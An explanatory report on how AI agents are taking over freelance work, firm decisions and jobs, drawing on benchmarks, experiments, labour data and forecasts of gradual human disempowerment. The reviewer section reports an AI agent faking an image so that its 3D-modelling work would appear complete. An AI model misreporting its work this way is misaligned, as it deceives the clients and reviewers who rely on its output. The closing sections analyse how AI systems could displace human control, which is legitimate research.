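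AI agents have run real shops less smoothly. Anthropic had Claude run a small business from its office in Project Vend, and a newspaper later tried a kiosk that started with $1,000 and had one agent in charge of sales and another as chief executive. Futurism reported that the kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Those agents used older models. More recently, an Andon Labs agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales while running a physical business, according to Distill Intelligence, but sales alone do not show that it made a profit. These tests also rank models against each other, so they do not show whether a competent shopkeeper would have earned more.

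### An edge that moves

The Remote Labor Index compares agents with people, and its results have changed more in a year than most of the historical advantages did in a decade. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, the median cost was $200 and the average cost was $633. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

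When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for that model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 per cent and cost a quarter more per token.

A success rate alone doesn't show that an agent has an advantage, because failed attempts also cost money. Suppose a client with a project that costs $633 tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if the agent's work is not good enough. The client pays for the attempt every time and for the freelancer whenever the attempt fails. The table assumes that each attempt uses the maximum budget the testers allowed, that Fable 5.2 had the same maximum as Fable 5, and that checking the work is free.

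| Best agent | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Average cost of trying the agent first | Compared with hiring a freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $647 | 2% more |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $683 | 8% more |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 | $521 | 18% less |

A client who tested agents in July could reasonably have decided that they were not worth the trouble, but by November that would have been wrong. The advantage also depends on the size of the project. If agents succeed 41.3 per cent of the time and each attempt costs $150, trying an agent first saves money only on projects that cost more than about $360, and most projects in the index cost less. At $50 an attempt, the threshold would fall to about $120. Lower prices alone could therefore make agents worthwhile for most of these projects.

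These changes come partly from better tools. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. Success varied more with the type of work than with how long it took people. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, but they still could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music. So even with an average success rate of 41 per cent, agents could be about to take over some kinds of freelance work completely while barely affecting others.

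The index measures labour more than decisions, because somebody has already decided what to commission and how much to spend before an agent receives a brief. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve talking to clients, physical work or results that take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that tasks like those in the index are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions.

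### Whether a human reviewer helps

People can keep a role in a firm of agents if they improve the agents' work, as the models of mixed firms assume. Evidence from the games market casts doubt on whether they do. A person directing a coding agent did worse there than an AI with one try, even though the person had three tries and could test each version.

In the chip-trading experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied how much control people had. They gave 243 participants access to the same model in three forms. As an advisor, the model suggested each move, which the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could also ignore the AI and make their own moves, and they often did.

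Groups with a delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the possible gain than the groups without AI in the earlier study. The improvement was 2.6 points with a coach and 0.6 with an advisor. Even the delegate's result is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. When they asked people which form they would choose for another game, 44 per cent picked the advisor and only 19 per cent the delegate, as many wanted to stay in control.

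Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players changed 29 per cent of the offers the advisor suggested, and they reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. When the coach commented on a decision to accept or reject an offer, players kept their original choice 96 per cent of the time.

The value of the completed trades does not fit this explanation very well. Successful offers made with the AI's help created almost as much value with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The difference was larger for offers that people made without AI, which created 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Perhaps players learned from the delegates' offers, or perhaps the better players chose to act for themselves when the alternative was to hand over control. Players also had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which left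 little time for careful review. The groups with a delegate, in which people still made about half of the offers themselves, did at least as well as simulated groups of agents only.

Human reviewers of the freelance projects caught faults that an AI judge missed. The Center for AI Safety built the judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. But it was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to catch this, and agents were still poor at operating such software. Human reviewers may lose this advantage as agents get better at using computers.

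Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose an agent makes the right choice between two options with probability *p*. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes but spoils a fraction *s* of its correct choices. The reviewer changes the overall success rate by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*,

which is positive only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Take the human reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60 per cent of errors and adds new ones in 4 per cent of cases. If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, this person raises the success rate by 8.8 percentage points. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the same person lowers it by 0.8 points. The break-even point is just under 94 per cent, and in practice it may be lower, because the mistakes of a better agent are probably harder to spot.

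The reviewer will probably stop being worth their pay before they start making results worse. At 93 per cent, they still improve the result by half a percentage point, but the firm has to pay them to read every case. It might keep them anyway because its managers, like the players in the trading game, prefer to stay in control.

Firms can benefit more from reviewers by choosing which cases they review. Suppose the agent is right in 98 per cent of routine cases and 70 per cent of unusual ones. The same reviewer would lower the success rate by 2.7 points on the routine cases and raise it by 15 points on the unusual ones. If the firm can tell them apart, it should send people only the unusual ones, as mortgage lenders did with applications marked "caution". Few experiments have tested arrangements like this. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments on people working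 with AI, only a few of which divided the authority to decide.

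## What deployed AI systems show so far

Experiments can measure how good an agent is at a task, but not how it affects a business that already has customers, staff and managers. Data from 2025 and 2026 provide some early evidence of those effects. Firms that use AI tend to do better than other firms, though AI may not be the reason. Employment of young people has fallen behind in the kinds of work AI can do, while experienced workers have seen little change. Few firms widely allow agents to make decisions without human approval.

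### AI use and firm growth

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Fifty-seven per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions. Firms that used AI more widely tended to perform better commercially.

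This could simply mean that successful firms adopt AI first. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that AI use was especially common in younger, more productive firms. The American plant data suggest that such firms would have grown faster than average even without AI. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin also reports that AI adopters in Census Bureau surveys perform better, but warns that the cause is hard to establish.

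Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences in how well firms are run. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) includes comparisons of this kind for large American companies between 2016 and 2025, and finds no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. But only 5.7 per cent of the companies, fewer than 30, had adopted AI deeply by 2025, up from 1 per cent in 2022. With so few, a 5 per cent advantage could easily go undetected.

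Randomised experiments deal with the problem better, because chance decides who gets the AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports several at a large online retailer, involving millions of users and products. The effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3 per cent increase, depending on where the retailer used AI. AI helped most where it added most to what the retailer was already doing. The four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 a year per consumer. These gains come from comparing the retailer with and without AI, and its competitors can install similar tools.

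A field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, discussed by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, comes closer to comparing firms with each other. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Compared with the rest, those startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Startup revenue is very uneven, so a few big successes may account for much of the difference in revenue.

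Any of these startups could have rented AI, so the difference came from knowing what to do with it. Know-how can therefore give a firm an advantage even when every firm has access to the same agents. That advantage may not last long, though, since in this case the researchers created it just by describing what other firms had done.

In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. If one group of firms got all of that gain and its rivals got none, the group would need more than 160 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent of a market, even with a responsiveness of 2, which is far above the estimates from plant data.

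AI may have a larger effect on which firms get started. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes a study of business registrations in which Junhui Jeff Cai and co-authors found that more first-time founders and founders with little money started firms after the release of ChatGPT. The new firms also had smaller founding teams. Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm* summarises work by Kim and Koning on venture-backed startups, in which companies built around AI had 25 per cent fewer employees and fewer layers of management. These companies may differ from other startups in many ways besides their use of AI, and they are too young for us to learn much about their survival. If they survive and win most new customers, they could shift market share even if they take no customers from established firms in their first years.

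### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a measure of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up.

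Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. By the end, the number in the most exposed groups was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 per cent.

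Firms mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing many more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them from those where it mainly helps them do the tasks. The falls in employment were concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising.

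The shortfall took 32 months to reach 15 per cent, in July 2025, and grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months. It therefore widened no faster in the last year than before, even though agents improved enormously in that year. Employers may be slow to respond to what agents can do, or much of the gap may have another cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than data from ADP's clients. In a shorter summary, they add that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt young workers most in the jobs that AI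 automates.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 14.3 log points in the most exposed industries and rose by 8.2 in the others, a gap of 22.5. The gap for 35- to 44-year-olds was 4.7, which is 17.8 log points smaller. In a national household survey, the difference between the two age groups' gaps was 12.7 log points. It fell to 2.0 when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, and a difference that small could be chance.

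They did the same calculation for two earlier periods, both before generative AI existed, and got 16.8 log points around the 2001 recession and 19.3 around the 2008–09 recession. Young workers in these industries evidently suffer whenever employers become cautious. But the recent case happened without a comparable recession, and employment of older workers in the exposed industries seems to have held up, whereas it fell in both earlier periods. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether AI is responsible.

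Danish records show almost no effect of AI on pay or working hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that had not. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. It also found almost no effect for early-career jobs, heavy users and workplaces that had invested a lot.

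Humlum and Vestergaard have better evidence about adoption than the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because they know who used AI, not just who had a job that AI could affect. But their evidence covers chatbots up to about the end of 2024, before firms used agents much. Even a precise estimate near zero is consistent with a loss of just under 1 per cent a year, which would be hard to see after two years but would add up to about a quarter after thirty.

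Studies of AI adoption by American firms have produced conflicting results on junior hiring. Meng and Chen report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff at adopting firms, while Baird and co-authors found that firms using GitHub's coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. One reason may be that firms differ in how extensively they adopt AI. Using the Census Bureau survey, Bonney and colleagues found that firms reported falling employment more often if they used AI in many business functions or invested heavily in it. Once they had accounted for this, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no significant difference. Giving employees a chatbot may therefore affect employment much less than rebuilding a department around AI.

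Few 23-year-olds have decision-making roles, so none of these studies shows people losing such roles, though that could happen later. Junior underwriters and analysts learn to judge difficult cases by first handling easy ones, so a firm that stops hiring them will have fewer people in ten years who can tell whether an agent's decision is sound.

### White-collar jobs and call centres

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll data, the shortfall comes mostly from hires that employers never made.

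The estimate depends on the trend line. There are about 31.9 million jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the trend, and the gap would disappear if trend growth since 2019 were about 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their evidence on job advertisements is more specific to AI, but the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

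Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because chatbots do much the same work as their staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and had not done so in any earlier quarter since the data began in 2009. The fall started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

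Yet the outsourcing industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its main centres (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its association (The Straits Times, November 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, believes that AI is helping the overseas industry grow (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

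Outsourcing in the Philippines could be growing even as AI agents take over some call-center work. The Philippine figure includes other outsourced office work, such as bookkeeping, and companies may be moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones while automating some of them. Replacing a worker in Manila with an AI agent also saves less money than replacing one in Ohio, so workers in Manila can compete with agents more easily. Growth in the Philippines is therefore weak evidence that people can compete with agents everywhere.

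The worldwide fall is small compared with the savings companies expect. Revelio Labs cites the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who said agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. For the people affected, the loss can still be serious. Of those in middle-income countries who moved to another job, only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

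### How much firms let agents decide

Usage data mostly show people handing tasks to AI, and they may still be making the decisions themselves. For example, a manager might ask an agent to compare five suppliers and then choose one. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) cites Appel and co-authors, who analysed millions of conversations with Claude and found that people used it slightly more often for help with a task than to automate it completely. People seem to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. The same paper cites McCain and co-authors, who found that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work with full autonomy in more than 40 per cent of sessions.

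*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also has data on Computer, an agent from the search company Perplexity that can browse, write code and use other software. It stopped to ask for approval in 24 per cent of sessions, and users interrupted it in only 4 per cent. Users might leave it alone because it does well or because they are not watching. Either way, an agent that works for half an hour makes many choices that its user never sees, such as which sources to trust and which options to leave out of a summary. These choices can give it some of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority", even if the user approves the final result.

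In a survey by Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, 10 per cent of organisations let AI agents make decisions without a human in several business functions at once. A company that lets an agent approve every refund, but nothing else, would not count. The survey covered more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and 12 industries. News reports in late 2026 said more broadly that only 10 per cent of companies let agents make decisions without a human. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), an article on a Russian marketing news site, traces that figure to the survey.

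The survey also doesn't measure what share of decisions agents make. If a retailer lets agents set a million prices a day and keeps people in charge of its 50 largest purchases, agents make close to 100 per cent of these decisions by number, but their share could be small by value. Executives also may not know how often staff approve an agent's proposal without reading it. The 10 per cent figure is best read as the share of companies with a broad policy of letting agents decide.

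The survey also found that nine in ten respondents wanted to be able to use models from different suppliers, but only 7 per cent of companies had a company-wide plan for keeping operations running if they changed supplier. A company without such a plan may find it hard to take decisions back from a vendor's agent.

A firm can automate a large part of a decision and leave the last step to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) describes an example from a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reading or listening to the interviews.

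Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by people, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI. The AI's follow-up questions drew out more relevant information, so the recruiters made better decisions. A firm can quickly measure the results of entry-level hiring, but not those of choosing a finance director, and few companies hire enough finance directors to run an experiment.

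### A prescribing pilot in Utah

Utah has written down in advance how human control over an AI system will loosen. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first for the US, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a doctor had made the original decision to prescribe them. Nolla's AI makes that decision itself, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

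For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

By the definition used here, the delegated share is zero for the first 100 patients and 100 per cent from the 101st, when the AI starts deciding cases without a person. Physicians review just as much in the second stage as in the first, but they can then only correct mistakes, not prevent them. This is the halfway arrangement from Aghion and Tirole's model. It is reasonable for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one without lasting harm, but it would be much riskier for a drug that can cause injury with the first dose.

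The number of patients reviewed also affects how likely the reviews are to reveal a problem. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 500. Reviewers therefore learn most in the second stage, after the AI has started to decide alone. A later weekly sample of, say, 20 patients would include such a mistake only about one week in five, so it could take months for anyone to notice that an update had made the AI slightly worse.

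The pilot is too new to have results, but it shows that a regulator can hand over decisions to AI on a fixed schedule. For Nolla's patients, AI decisions replace human approval after only 100 people have been treated.

### From savings on tasks to market share

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, by researchers at Harvard Business School and Perplexity, reported the largest savings of the agent studies. It compared Perplexity's agent, Computer, with the company's ordinary search product, using 10,000 cases between February and May 2026 in which the same person had given both products an almost identical request. The researchers estimated that the average task would take a person 269 minutes with search and 36 with Computer. They estimated that Computer reduced the total cost, including the cost of the models, by 94 per cent.

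The researchers estimated how long the work would have taken people, without timing anyone. They assigned a number of minutes to each step Computer took, such as 15 for writing a file, 10 for editing one, 5 for running a command and none for a web search. By this count, an agent that wrote 8 files, made 10 edits and ran 10 commands would have saved a person 270 minutes. The 36 minutes consist of the 26 that Computer worked, on average, and an assumed 10 for the user to write the request and check the result.

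A person might do the job in fewer steps, because agents often rewrite the same file several times. As a check, the researchers asked a language model to estimate the human time from the request alone, and got 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 users about how they had worked before. Even if the assumed times were seven times too high, Computer would still be slightly faster on average. The larger doubt is whether people would otherwise have done these tasks at all. If a shop owner asks Computer for a market analysis they would never have spent four hours on, the owner gains an analysis, but the shop's costs do not fall. The sample also came from early users, many of them enthusiasts, and Perplexity sells the product.

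If the 94 per cent saving is right and tasks like these make up 5 per cent of a firm's costs, its total costs fall by 4.7 per cent, about the same as the advantage of the AI-run claims processor. With an elasticity of substitution of 5, a group of firms with that saving would go from 50 to 55 per cent of the market, but only if its rivals did not respond. Jarmin reports that about one in four firms, presumably of those that use AI, uses it to replace tasks that workers did, and that most of these firms replace only a small number of tasks.

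Productivity gains also shrink before they reach the customer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* cites Demirer and co-authors' study of more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and released software by 30 per cent. People still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to release it, and these steps did not speed up as much. Mortgage lenders had the same problem when they automated underwriting.

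Fixing this means reorganising the firm, which costs money before it saves any. Fruits and Stout describe the "productivity J-curve", a theory by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson in which measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms retrain staff and redesign their processes, then rises. The theory would explain why so many executives see no effect yet. But a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same pattern for the first few years, so we cannot tell from today's flat figures whether gains will follow. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how companies use ChatGPT, argues that adoption is only the beginning of deployment and may at first widen existing differences between firms. If so, firms that were already ahead would be the first to gain market share.

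Market shares also stay the same when rivals all adopt the same agent, however much work it takes over. But the jump in Remote Labor Index scores during 2026 suggests that agents are improving fast enough to make studies of 2024 or 2025 out of date.

### Firms that brought people back

Some firms replaced people with AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

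In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

Both firms measured the cost of a call correctly, but Klarna misjudged quality and the bank misjudged how much work remained, both of which are harder to measure. Neither gave up on AI. Klarna brought back some people while automating more, and by late 2025 it said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The systems in both cases were much weaker than those of late 2026, and firms that replaced people successfully were less likely to make news.

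These reversals were easy because the skills were still available. The bank's staff had not left yet, and Klarna could train new people in weeks. An insurer that had hired no junior underwriters for ten years would find it much harder to switch back to people if it discovered that its agents were making bad decisions.

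## Forecasts of how fast AI could take over decision-making roles

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction, but it doesn't say when. Several forecasts do give dates, but mostly for what AI will be able to do or how much it will produce. Either could happen decades before AI makes most decisions.

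### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think people have more influence, though less visibly, because these institutions need their work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn wages, which they can then spend on coffee themselves. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content.

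AI could end this dependence by outcompeting people in nearly every kind of work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. If AI can also do the complex tasks, including choosing investments and suppliers, people may have no other work to move on to.

Decision-makers come under pressure to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that let AI decide. Firms can copy an AI for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws that have few equivalents for AI. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for that job, so firms have fewer people to choose from later.

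In the last step, institutions stop depending on human participation. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that protect human roles, so each loss of influence makes the next one harder to prevent. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state benefits but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

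The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Competition between firms seems too weak to cause the second step by itself, since the plant data suggest that a firm with slightly higher costs can survive for a very long time. Voluntary adoption is more likely to bring it about, as it did among mortgage lenders within a few years. The last step is the hardest to test, because no economy or state has ever run without people's work.

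### Objections and replies

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi answers several objections by the economist Tyler Cowen, including his question of when humans were ever in control. The blogger accepts that no single group ever was, but argues that outcomes came mostly from people's choices, and that systems which failed people badly enough eventually had to change because they needed people's cooperation.

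Cowen also doubts that AI systems would collude against people, since Chinese and American systems, for example, have little reason to cooperate. He considers lasting checks and balances between systems much more likely. But AI systems could replace human decision-makers without colluding. If they compete fiercely on behalf of different owners, each owner has more reason to remove a slow human from the process, so checks and balances may not protect human roles.

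Ownership is a more serious difficulty for the argument, because people who own AI systems should be able to direct them and keep the profits. According to thezvi, owners who want to approve every step will lose to owners who give an AI a goal and let it pursue that goal alone. Owners may therefore give up individual decisions, but an owner who chooses the goal and can change it later still has a good deal of control. Shareholders in large companies have long had a similar arrangement. Owners could also use AI to monitor their other AI systems and invest their money. So the argument is stronger for people who live on wages than for people with capital, at least while AI systems reliably do what their owners want and governments protect property.

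Others accept that people will lose influence but question whether this is bad. Commenting on a forum post of Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and that few people now regret that change. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, used the same history as a warning in an interview with the podcaster Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

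Barnett's comparison is only partly reassuring, because aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, housing and laws as they did, while AI systems might not need these things. Duvenaud's example of kings has a different weakness. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were overthrown in revolutions and beheaded, so their loss of power was not too gradual to notice.

### What the dated forecasts assume

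Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can also replace them, and total output is

*Y* = *K*^*α* [*A*(*L* + *ωM*)]^(1 − *α*),

where *K* is capital, *A* is technology, *L* is the number of human workers, *M* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is an agent's productivity relative to a person's. The exponent *α* is 0.35. Because the formula simply adds agents to people, an agent can do anything a worker can. Sytsma assumes that *ω* is between 1 and 10, so agents are never worse than people, and that the economy adjusts to them without friction.

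Across 1,000 simulations, growth averages 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. By 2045, the Agent World economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. Median growth in Agent World is 4.6 per cent, which would make its economy only about 65 per cent larger than Tool World's after 20 years. The gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma allows to vary by a factor of 1,000.

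Sytsma presents the scenarios as boundaries, not predictions. Each scenario assumes from the start whether agents may act on their own, so the scenarios don't forecast who will make decisions. They are more useful for estimating how tempting it would be to let agents decide. Sytsma calculates that restricting AI to tools would make sense through 2045 only if the safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. A government that expected gains of this size from agents would find it expensive to keep people in charge.

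Economies grow by far the fastest in the simulations where AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers. Agents are cheap and capable in these simulations, which raises both their share of research and the economy's growth, so the pattern does not show how much a country would gain by replacing its last few human researchers.

In *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025) forecast the share of work that AI does. One of their models uses the replicator equation, with a displacement rate of roughly *r* times the gap between AI's payoff and people's. They set *r* to 0.2. For routine work, they assume AI's payoff is 0.2 higher than people's in 2025 and the gap widens by 0.05 a year, so the displacement rate rises from 0.04 to about 0.23 by the end of the simulation. For complex work, they assume people's payoff is 0.7 higher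 and this lead shrinks by only 0.02 a year, so AI's share falls from 5 to 0.6 per cent by 2045 and would not start to rise until about 2060. With routine work as 60 per cent of the total, AI's overall share rises from 20 per cent in 2025 to 53 per cent in 2045, an average displacement rate of about 0.075.

These figures follow directly from the assumptions. The paper gives no more reason to set *r* at 0.2 than at 0.1, and at 0.1 AI would do about 38 per cent of work in 2045. A simpler model in the same paper reaches 64.5 per cent, using rates that Alpay and colleagues describe as illustrative. For a third model, they chose the payoffs to produce a rise from about 10 to about 60 per cent. The replicator model assumes that people keep doing complex work, which includes strategic decisions.

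The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecast on measurements of AI progress. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather do without human researchers than without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

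Their most important evidence comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the combined test score of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed, which implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but the public report omits the evidence it used to do so.

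The forecasters have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was only about 65 per cent as fast as their earlier scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their forecast dates had hardly moved. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November.

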